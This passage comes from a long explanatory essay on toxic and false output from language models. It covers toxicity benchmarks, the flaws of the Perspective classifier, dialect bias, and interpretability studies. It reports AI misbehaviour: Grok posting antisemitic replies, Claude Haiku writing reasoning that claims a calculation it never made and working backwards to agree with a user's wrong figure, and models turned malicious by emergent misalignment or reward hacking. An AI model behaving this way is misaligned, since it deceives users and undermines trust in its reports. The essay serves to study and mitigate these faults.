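| CTRL | 0.73 | 0.52 | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 0.71 | 0.49 | 82% | 44% |

The figures of around 50% for harmless prompts sound as if half of all the continuations were abusive, but they are compatible with a much lower rate. If each continuation has a chance $p$ of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 is

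$$1-(1-p)^{25}$$

which reaches 50% when $p$ is only about 2.7%. Some prompts are riskier than others, so the true average must have been somewhat higher than that. It would still be too high for a product. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google model of the following year, calls even one toxic suggestion in 100 likely to be very problematic.

Gehman and colleagues found that the toxicity of a sentence was usually in one half of it. Half of their sentences scored 0.5 or more as a whole, but only 22,000 of the prompts did, so at least a third of the "harmless" prompts must be the openings of toxic sentences. A model that predicts web text well ought to finish some of those abusively. Among the prompts that drew highly toxic text from every model, the innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or to break off in a phrase such as "full of". An ordinary request, such as one for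 a recipe, would have carried a much smaller risk. Still, the experiment shows that screening prompts for abusive words could not have kept these models from producing toxic text.

None of the five models had gone through the post-training that turns a model into a chatbot, so the results apply to raw text predictors from 2018 to 2020. The test remained in use long after those models were superseded, and it continued to depend on Perspective.

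### How Perspective scores text and where it errs

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017 to help publishers moderate comments. It defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. People labelled comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other sites, and Jigsaw trained a neural network to predict the labels.

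Gehman and colleagues treated Perspective's score as the probability that a text is toxic. When three of them judged samples themselves, they agreed with Perspective on 88% of web documents but only 80% of passages written by GPT-2, so the classifier was less reliable on the generated text they were using it to grade.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object to reading the Perspective score as a probability in real text, because Jigsaw normalised it on a set of comments of which half were toxic. In such a set, a score of 0.7 would mean that 70% of comments with that score are toxic. In a forum where 2% of comments are toxic, harmless comments are 49 times as common as toxic ones, so the ratio of toxic to harmless comments at that score changes from 7 to 3 to 7 to 147, and only about 5% are toxic. This matters less for ranking two models than for estimating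 how much toxic text either of them writes.

Perspective receives only the text, with no information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. Many of its known errors follow from this. For example, "He called me a worthless idiot, and nobody should have to put up with that" reports an insult without insulting anyone. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. They cite findings that it mislabels such replies to abuse and overestimates the toxicity of slurs that a group has reclaimed. It also overestimates the toxicity of African American English. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

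Perspective makes the opposite error with polite prejudice. It systematically misses hatred that a reader has to infer, such as "They are lovely people, but I would never hire one". Its scores also vary between languages for no good reason. One abusive word scored 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi, while German text scored higher than comparable text in other languages. A low score for a chatbot's answers in Hindi may therefore be a poor measure of how abusive they are. Jigsaw did not document who had labelled the comments or what instructions they followed, so outsiders can measure these disparities but cannot trace their cause.

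Jigsaw also retrained the classifier from time to time without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* in 2023, about 10,000 had changed from toxic to harmless and 232 from harmless to toxic, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on a widely used benchmark. A newer model could appear less toxic than an older one only because the classifier had changed between the two tests. GPT-3 had a toxicity probability of 50% on harmless prompts in 2020 and 31% in Wang and colleagues' 2023 table. The two tests used different selections of phrases, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the classifier.

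Jigsaw is closing Perspective after December 31, 2026, and is offering no help with migration. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. Once it closes, nobody will be able to check an old score by running the text again. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so later tools can still be compared with it.

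The available substitutes have some of the same faults:

- Detoxify, the most used open alternative, learned from comments that Jigsaw had released, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages to Perspective's eighteen, and its own documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the tone.
- OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into thirteen fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name.
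- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which anyone can download, take a written definition of the forbidden content as part of their input. This helps with context, but two teams that write different definitions will get scores that cannot be compared.

For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or a calibrated classifier with public weights. Human labels are slow to collect, and people disagree about what is toxic. But a published record of their disagreements would be more informative than Perspective's single score.

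### Filtering the training text

If abusive output comes from abusive text, developers can remove that text before training. Gehman and colleagues found some early evidence that cleaner text helps. When they trained GPT-2 further on only non-toxic pages, its toxicity probability fell from 48% to 23% on harmless prompts and from 88% to 59% on toxic ones. Blocking a list of slurs and swearwords lowered the figure for harmless prompts only to 43%. Google and DeepMind have reported filtering training text with Perspective.

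Filtering training data with a classifier reproduces the classifier's errors. If Perspective overrates the toxicity of African American English, filtering with it removes more of that dialect than of others, a risk that Gehman and colleagues pointed out in 2020. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. Filters are probably not the only reason, since the dialect may already be rare on the pages that developers collect. But the less of it a model is trained on, the less accurately the model is likely to interpret what its speakers write. A test that uses Perspective won't reveal this problem, because a model that never writes in the dialect will get a lower toxicity score.

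Filtering also has a drawback for controlling toxicity, because a model that has seen little abuse is worse at recognising it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether some abuse in the training text might make a model easier to clean up afterwards. They trained a series of small models, each with a billion weights, on the same amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse. These posts made up between 0 and 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including steering, which shifts the network's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text while the model is writing.

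The table gives Perspective's scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for continuations of 3,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*.

| Treatment after pre-training | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference tuning | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

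Training on 4chan posts made the untreated model more abusive but every treated model less abusive. Li and colleagues think a model trained on more examples of abuse represents abuse more separately from everything else, so a developer can suppress it with less damage to the rest. In support, they found that simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity identified toxic text slightly better when the model had been trained on 4chan posts.

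Li and colleagues overstate their result when they call it a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text. The models were tiny by current standards, and the benefit to steering shrank again once 4chan made up more than 10% of the text. Supervised fine-tuning gained very little from the 4chan posts. The models trained on those posts had also read more text overall, and the study did not test the same amount of extra text from a polite forum. Strong steering made both kinds of model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Li and colleagues also report that the 4chan model resisted attacks better when strongly steered, but the attacks succeeded 77 times out of 200 against 92 for the other model, and that difference could easily be chance. The preference-tuning result is the most interesting, because developers already use that method on most chatbots. Filtering less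 would also keep some of the dialect text that Perspective wrongly flags, although Li and colleagues did not study this.

### Post-training, and how Grok became abusive again

Post-training has the larger effect on the chatbots people use, but Wang and colleagues undid that effect with a hostile instruction alone. One explanation, which Li and colleagues take from earlier work, is that post-training bypasses the parts of the network that produce abusive text but leaves them in place.

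Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X, has produced toxic language in public without a researcher trying to provoke it. On July 8, 2025, a few days after Musk had promised that an update would improve it, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

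xAI apologised that weekend. Its statement, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes, traced the posts to an update in the software that feeds the bot. For 16 hours, old code that should no longer have been in use had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. So when users wrote hateful posts, Grok answered in kind. As JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic violent content* reports, the company suspended Grok's posting, removed the code, overhauled the system and promised to publish the new system prompt, which is the standing instruction that a chatbot receives before every conversation.

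xAI added that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. This is the company's own account, and outsiders cannot check it. If it is right, the network that praised Hitler on July 8 was the same one that had been giving acceptable answers before the update, and only the text around the user's post had changed. The model was therefore not the trigger, but it must have been able to write such things all along. xAI also found and removed the trigger without having to read the network's weights, because the trigger was in ordinary software.

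According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Grok had already engaged in Holocaust denial two months earlier, in May, and repeatedly brought up a false "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and made the prompt public. In 2016, Twitter users baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler within a day of its release.

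The July posts caused a second problem. xAI's next model, Grok 4, had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its answer. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about these systems, quotes xAI's explanation and the line it added to the prompt, which told Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of earlier versions. The earlier model's abusive output had become web text that the new model retrieved through search, as models also retrieve the Pravda network's false stories.

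### Prejudice without abusive words

A model can treat people badly without writing anything a toxicity classifier would flag. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested 12 models for this, including versions of GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They adapted a method from linguistics in which people hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in African American English and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in standard American English. Without mentioning race, they asked the models what the speaker was like.

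Studies of this kind compare the probabilities that a model gives to an adjective such as "lazy" after each version. A common score is the difference of their logarithms,

$$q = \log p(\text{lazy} \mid \text{dialect}) - \log p(\text{lazy} \mid \text{standard})$$

which is zero if the dialect makes no difference. A $q$ of 0.18 means that the model is about 20% more likely to choose the word for the dialect speaker.

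Hofmann and colleagues found that the adjectives GPT-2 and two other early models associated most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The models' associations were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that white Americans reported in a series of surveys that began in 1933. Yet the models' answers were much more favourable when the question named African Americans. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained on human preferences, the leading associations were all positive when the question named the group and all negative when only the dialect indicated it. The models also matched dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs, and in a hypothetical murder trial they chose the death penalty more often for a defendant who spoke the dialect.

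Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text with random errors. They concluded that a general bias against unfamiliar or careless writing could not account for the result. They infer that preference training hides a model's racism without reducing it. This is plausible because people who rate answers can easily penalise an open slur but will rarely see two answers that differ only in the user's dialect. However, the inference rests on two post-trained models from one company.

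Later work on other models supports the main finding but complicates the rest. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate 2,019 tweets in African American English and their standard English translations. The models scored each text from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness, and all three rated the standard version more favourably on nearly every trait. When the models rated the tweets one at a time, the differences were mostly small to moderate, and clearest in how articulate the writing seemed. When they rated both versions together, the gap usually widened, in DeepSeek-V3 by about half on average. The effect was weaker in other versions of Llama. Using a model to rank job applicants against one another is closer to the side-by-side test, so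 tests on single texts may understate the problem.

Kondapally and colleagues disagree with Hofmann and colleagues about open prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues found the models favourable when race was mentioned explicitly. But when Kondapally and colleagues told the models which tweet was in which dialect, the gap in side-by-side comparisons grew in DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model. Their prompts named a way of writing, whereas those of Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people. Post-training has probably taught models to speak well of such groups, but naming a dialect may not prompt equally careful answers.

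In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested ten downloadable models on 260 sentences in four kinds of English, asking each model to judge the speaker as a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. On average, negative adjectives were about 17% more likely after African American English than after the standard version, and positive ones about 11% less likely. As a control, they replaced the dialect sentences with trivial differences, such as whether a person likes red or blue. These differences also changed the scores, and the dialect effects were only modestly larger. The direction of the dialect effect was more consistent than its size. All ten models leaned towards negative adjectives for African American English when judging roommates, and nine did when judging neighbours.

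Abdullah and Orji's results for Nigerian Pidgin are harder to interpret. The models were more than twice as likely to describe a neighbour as "foreign" if the neighbour used Pidgin. But for a tenant who used it, both "unreliable" and "reliable" became more likely, with a larger increase for "reliable", and a prejudice should not raise both. The models also predicted Pidgin much less accurately than standard English, so part of what the study measured may be the models' unfamiliarity with it. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them. The models associated fewer negative adjectives with Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in schools and offices, than with standard American English. This suggests that they respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to the race or nationality of its speakers.

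Kondapally and colleagues also tried to close the gap by training Llama to give each tweet in African American English the rating it had given the standard version. When Llama rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank on about half of the traits, including laziness and incoherence, but grew on others, including intelligence and aggression. When it rated the two versions side by side, the gap grew on most traits. Telling the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results varied with the wording of the request and from run to run.

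## What opacity prevents, and what opening the model has changed

People who blame opacity would expect Llama's mixed results, because Kondapally and colleagues were retraining a network whose internal workings they could not interpret. On that view, opacity hinders four jobs: finding out why a model produced an output, repairing the fault without causing new ones, confirming that a bad tendency has gone, and letting outsiders check the developer's work. Researchers can now interpret parts of some networks, so they can see how much each job depended on that ability.

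### Why Claude invented an answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's small commercial model from October 2024, reached particular answers. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of Haiku with 30 million features, few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The researchers could then graph, for any one prompt, which features raised or lowered the activity of which others.

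Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely. Because the graph describes an imitation of Haiku, it could be wrong about Haiku itself, so the researchers also intervened in Haiku. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

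The researchers used the same method to study invented answers. Haiku completed the phrase "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Batkin is not a known sportsman, but training a model to predict the next word encourages it to guess. When the researchers asked about Batkin's sport in a chat, Haiku answered that it had no record of him. They traced this refusal to a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. When a question is about someone famous, such as Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "Basketball". When the researchers boosted these features on the Batkin question, Haiku named apparently random sports, including chess.

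This switch can also misfire without intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the familiarity features, and these inhibited the "can't answer" group even though the model could not name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It also declined, without intervention, when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors.

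Kalai and colleagues' proof explains why a base model guesses. The Karpathy case adds a reason why post-training doesn't always stop the guessing. The model's refusals depend partly on whether a name is familiar, and a model can have seen a name thousands of times without having learned the fact in question. If that is right, models should invent facts most often about moderately well-known people, although Lindsey and colleagues did not test this. Ferrando and colleagues had already found features for known and unknown names in a small Google model, so the mechanism is probably not unique to Claude.

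The explanation is incomplete even for these examples. Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not make Haiku decline to answer, and the researchers had to push features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects. They estimate their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and chose their published examples from the successes.

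The method also has a weakness that matters more for toxicity. It shows which active features contributed to an output, but not why other features stayed inactive. When a chatbot writes something abusive, people usually want to know why its safety training did not prevent it, which means asking why certain features were inactive. The researchers had this problem with a trick prompt that got Haiku to spell out the name of a weapon from initial letters and start giving instructions before it refused. The graph could not show why the refusal features had failed to activate at once, so the researchers guessed the cause and tested the guess by manually activating a feature for weapon-making, which produced an immediate refusal.

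So people who have a model's weights can now sometimes see what causes a given false output, though it takes a lot of work. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the same research, still says that the company does not understand how models do most of what they do.

### Whether written reasoning gives the cause

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it is much easier than tracing features, but the text may not describe what the network did. Lindsey and colleagues compared the written reasoning with the network's computation on three arithmetic problems.

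When Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it working from the square root of 64, as its written steps suggested. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it was using a calculator, which it did not have. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, so the answer was apparently a guess. A third problem also required multiplying the cosine by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4. Haiku worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote 0.8 as though it had computed the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's figure, Haiku's written reasoning changed to arrive at the new one, but a wrong hint about the square root did not change its answer.

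When a model calculates backwards from a user's mistaken figure, the user sees what looks like independent working that supports it. This is a worse version of accepting a false premise. But Lindsey and colleagues examined only three artificial problems, and had a good idea beforehand of what they would find. They also cannot rule out that their method missed a calculation. Their examples show that written reasoning can misdescribe the cause of an answer, but not how often it does.

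*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a possible way to check, called the "Jacobian lens". This technique finds the representations that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does so. The paper calls these collectively the J-space and reports that they carry the intermediate steps of silent reasoning. For example, once "France" is active there, the model can use it to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent. An auditor using such a lens might notice a user's suggested answer in the J-space before the model had written any working.

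The lens looks less promising for invented facts. According to Anthropic, the J-space plays no part in recalling simple facts or speaking fluently. When the researchers prevented Claude from using it, the model still conversed normally but "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". A wrong birthday probably comes from simple recall, so the J-space may contain no trace of the error. Independent work on the technique has only begun. Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* reproduces one small example on an open model.

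### Correcting a fact without finding it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether knowing where a network stores a fact helps someone correct it. The tests used GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, and 652 facts that it already got right.

To locate a fact, they used a method called causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then ran the noisy prompt again, but copied in the network's original activity at a few neighbouring layers. If "Seattle" recovered, they took those layers to hold information about the fact. They measured the recovery as

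$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

so a restored probability of 0.462 would give a tracing effect of 0.5.

Next they edited each fact with ROME, which makes a small change to the weights of one layer, to replace the true answer with a false one. ROME normally edits layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers. Edits at that layer achieved, on average, 99% of the greatest possible increase in the probability of the new answer. The figure was above 96% at every other layer the researchers tried except the last, including layers where tracing had found little. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful on facts that tracing had located there, with a correlation of −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

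The relationship may be weak partly because the edits worked almost everywhere, leaving little variation for location to explain. This is still a problem for the opacity claim, because an editor could change the fact without knowing where it was stored. Hase and colleagues also tried four variants of the task. In the variant designed to be most like tracing, the tracing results helped somewhat to predict whether an edit would work, but the choice of layer predicted it much better.

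A repair has to do more than change one answer. An edit that changes a model's answer to "Paris is located in" should also change its answer to "Paris is situated in", but not its answer for Marseille. Hase and colleagues scored their edits for both. Those scores don't measure whether the model also updates other facts that follow from the edited one. For example, if an edit moved the Space Needle to Boston, the model should also place it in Massachusetts.

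The editor must also know which answers are wrong. If a model lacks a fifth of the birthdays it might be asked for, someone would have to look up each missing birthday and make a separate edit for it. Editing suits a known error that keeps coming back, such as an outdated rule about mail ballots. It can also do harm. All 652 edits put a falsehood into the model, and anyone who can download a model's weights could do the same.

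### Suppressing toxicity without removing it

The suggestion that post-training bypasses a model's capacity for abuse and leaves it in place comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They worked on a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights. Part of each layer in such a network computes a sum

$$m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + \dots + m_n v_n$$

with one term for each neuron. The vector $v_i$ is a fixed list of numbers that makes certain words more likely, and $m_i$ measures how active the neuron is on the current text. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from GPT-2's internal activity, and then looked for the vectors that pointed in the same direction as the classifier. Several of the 128 they picked out favoured swearwords or insults.

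Lee and colleagues then trained GPT-2 on pairs of continuations, one toxic and one not, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference tuning. On 1,199 prompts chosen because they draw extremely toxic text, the model's toxicity score on Perspective fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors had not changed, and the rest of the network had changed very little, but many tiny changes to the weights together made the toxic neurons less active. Before the training, GPT-2's most likely next word after "You are such a piece of" was a swearword. Afterwards it was "work", but the swearword was still the third most likely. They could make the model produce toxic text again just by reactivating the toxic vectors.

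Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, dispute part of this account. They took models that had not had the training, set only the toxic neurons to the activity they would have had after it, and measured how much of the improvement appeared. In GPT-2, training lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.210 on the Detoxify classifier. Changing the 256 most toxic neurons lowered it only to 0.465, so these neurons accounted for

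$$\frac{0.545 - 0.465}{0.545 - 0.210} \approx 24\%$$

of the effect. The share was 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small changes across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of them moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it.

Both teams found that training barely changed the weights, so they agree that it did not delete much. They disagree about how many neurons do the suppressing. If a few neurons did most of it, a developer could monitor or remove them, but if the effect is spread over the whole network, checking a short list of neurons will not confirm that the tendency has gone.

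Yang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the benefits of training by directly adjusting the network's activity while it generated text. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Lower perplexity means better prediction of ordinary text, and higher overlap means the model's continuations share more words with the original Wikipedia sentences.

| Treatment | Toxicity | Log perplexity | Word overlap |
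|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 1.94 | 0.225 |
| Preference tuning | 0.241 | 2.69 | 0.221 |
| Mild direct editing | 0.241 | 1.96 | 0.196 |
| Strong direct editing | 0.045 | 2.19 | 0.186 |

Mild editing reduced toxicity as much as the training did, with less damage on one measure of quality and more on the other. Strong editing removed most of the remaining toxicity but reduced the overlap further. Because the researchers knew where to intervene, they could reduce toxicity without retraining, but the edits still had side effects.

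All these models are small, and each was trained briefly against a single fault. Commercial chatbots go through much longer post-training, which may alter them more deeply. But the results are consistent with how easily a hostile instruction undid the post-training of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### The toxic persona feature

Research on emergent misalignment provides the best evidence that examining a model's internals can give control over abusive behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers that contained deliberate security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

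Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The training examples had nothing to do with crime, so someone who read only the training data might not have predicted this.

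To find the cause, the OpenAI team split the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features and compared them before and after the bad training. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and added each one in turn to the activity of the original GPT-4o. In symbols, if $h$ is the network's activity at the middle layer and $d$ is the direction of a feature, they replaced $h$ with

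$$h + \alpha d$$

where a positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. They narrowed the list to ten features that made the original model misbehave when strengthened and improved the badly trained models when weakened. In ordinary text, the most powerful of them responded to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. The rise in its activity also separated every misaligned model from every well-behaved one in their comparison of training subjects.

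Checking the toxic persona feature also revealed problems that ordinary tests missed. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions, misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. But the feature was already noticeably more active at 5%, when the model still scored 0% on the misbehaviour test. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which likewise scored 0% but had become more deceptive in other ways.

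This success applies only partly to the two harms. The test counted malicious intent and encouragement of illegal or unethical acts, but a model can recommend a Ponzi scheme in language that Perspective would not flag as toxic. The toxic persona feature was also of little use for falsehood. Strengthening it led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while strengthening a different feature, associated with sarcasm and satire, increased factual errors. A developer who monitored only the toxic persona could therefore miss a model that was becoming less truthful.

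The researchers also did not need the feature, or any other access to the network's internals, to repair the model. Training the GPT-4o that had learned from insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misbehaviour to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. However, some kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original level, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Looking inside the model seems to have been more useful here for detecting the fault than for fixing it.

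The written reasoning was also more informative in this case than in Haiku's arithmetic. When the OpenAI team used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for bad advice, its reasoning sometimes mentioned adopting another persona, such as a "bad boy". Written reasoning can therefore contain a real clue to the cause, but a lack of suspicious reasoning doesn't show that nothing is wrong.

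Wang and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge that their case was easy. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, had questions that brought it out, and were comparing a model before and after a brief round of training. When they left out the test questions and looked only at activity on the training examples, the toxic persona feature was still among the 100 whose activity had risen most, but someone would still have had to read through those 100 and recognise the dangerous one.

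Outside researchers have since found similar features in four models that anyone can download. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, made a well-behaved model misbehave in up to 62% of its answers by strengthening a single feature, and used the same method to bring misaligned models almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents from an open training collection for text associated with these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Such stories are a plausible origin of the features, though only retraining a model without them could confirm this. Even if confirmed, the finding would be hard to act on, because a developer would have to remove a great deal of fiction.

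### What outsiders can audit

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI each traced one of their own company's models. Outsiders could not have run either study, because neither company publishes the weights of the model it traced. Yang and colleagues worked on downloadable models instead, as did Vetter and colleagues.

A company can be reasonably open about how it built a model without publishing the weights, but most disclose little. The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index dates from December 2025, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported it as current in mid-October 2026. Wan and colleagues sort the 13 companies it covers into three groups.

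| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to businesses, while the best-known chatbots come from lower-scoring companies. According to Stanford HAI, xAI discloses nothing about its training data, its models' risks or what it does to reduce them. Outsiders also could not check xAI's explanation of Grok's antisemitic posts.

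No company adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports, so outsiders have no good way to tell how much of a high score on a public truthfulness test comes from memorization. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size. According to Stanford CRFM, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to prepare a report for the 2025 edition, down from 74% in 2024.

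Downloadable models remove only some of this opacity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data description required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. An outsider can look for a toxic persona feature in such a model but usually can't search the training text for its source. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), covering Stanford's yearly AI Index, reports that developers rarely share their training code, so other teams struggle to reproduce published results.

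A company's high transparency score, such as IBM's 95, does not make its models truthful or show how often they are wrong. NewsGuard, NPR, and de la Fuente and colleagues measured errors despite companies' secrecy, but that secrecy made the causes much harder to establish.

### Control without understanding

Developers have considerably reduced misinformation and toxicity without examining how their networks work internally. Post-training made GPT-3's successors far less toxic on harmless prompts and, according to OpenAI, made GPT-4 much more truthful. Ordinary fine-tuning also led Haiku to decline questions about unfamiliar people. Apparently nobody designed the "can't answer" features involved, and Lindsey and colleagues described them only after the model was on sale.

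People who defend the opacity claim can reply that these are improvements in average behaviour, which a hostile instruction can undo, and that the toxic persona feature became more active when the usual test detected no problem. This is a good argument for inspecting a model's internals as well as testing its behaviour, but it does not show that inspection is enough, because nobody has yet used it to demonstrate that a large commercial model is free of a given tendency.

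Some falsehoods would persist even if people could fully understand how a model works. When a chatbot repeats a story from the Pravda network, a complete trace of its computation would show that the story came from a web page, which a reader can often learn from the citation. The useful fix is to choose better sources, which doesn't require understanding the model's weights.

The claim that models produce false and toxic text often enough to matter never depended on opacity. People can now see the causes of some outputs but not most, and outsiders can see much less than developers. The weakest part of the argument is its conclusion that people therefore cannot reliably fix the fault. Developers have improved models' average behaviour without finding the causes. Opacity may still prevent them from guaranteeing that a model will withstand a determined user, but the researchers who did find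 causes have not produced such guarantees either.

The conclusion that people should check outputs before relying on them still stands, and the interpretability results strengthen it. They also suggest that a check might use the network's internal activity. Haiku's familiarity features were active on the Karpathy question but weaker than on the Jordan question, so the network's activity differed between a guess and a known answer, even though the wording of the guess gave no sign of doubt.

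## Estimating how uncertain a model is

Besides internal activity, researchers have based uncertainty estimates on the probabilities of the words in an answer, the model's assessment of its own answer, and the variation between repeated answers. Computing these estimates doesn't require understanding the model's weights, but some need data that companies may not release, so secrecy is more of an obstacle here than the difficulty of interpreting the model's internals.

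### Token probabilities

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each one. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, which makes long answers look doubtful just because they are long. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.51 and a ten-token answer 0.11, although the model was equally sure at each step. Researchers therefore often use the average instead, called the length-normalised log-likelihood:

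$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $s_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer, $s_{<i}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $N$ is the number of tokens. In the example, both answers have an average of $\ln 0.8$, or about −0.22. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) report in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this correction has had some success in practice but little theoretical justification.

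The score takes almost no extra computation, because the software computes the probabilities anyway, but the developer has to release them. OpenAI had not released them for GPT-4 when Farquhar and colleagues ran their tests. The score also doesn't separate doubt about the fact from doubt about the wording. Suppose a model always answers that the capital of France is Paris, but is equally likely to write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Each version has a probability of only a third, so the answer looks doubtful.

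### The model's verdict on its own answer

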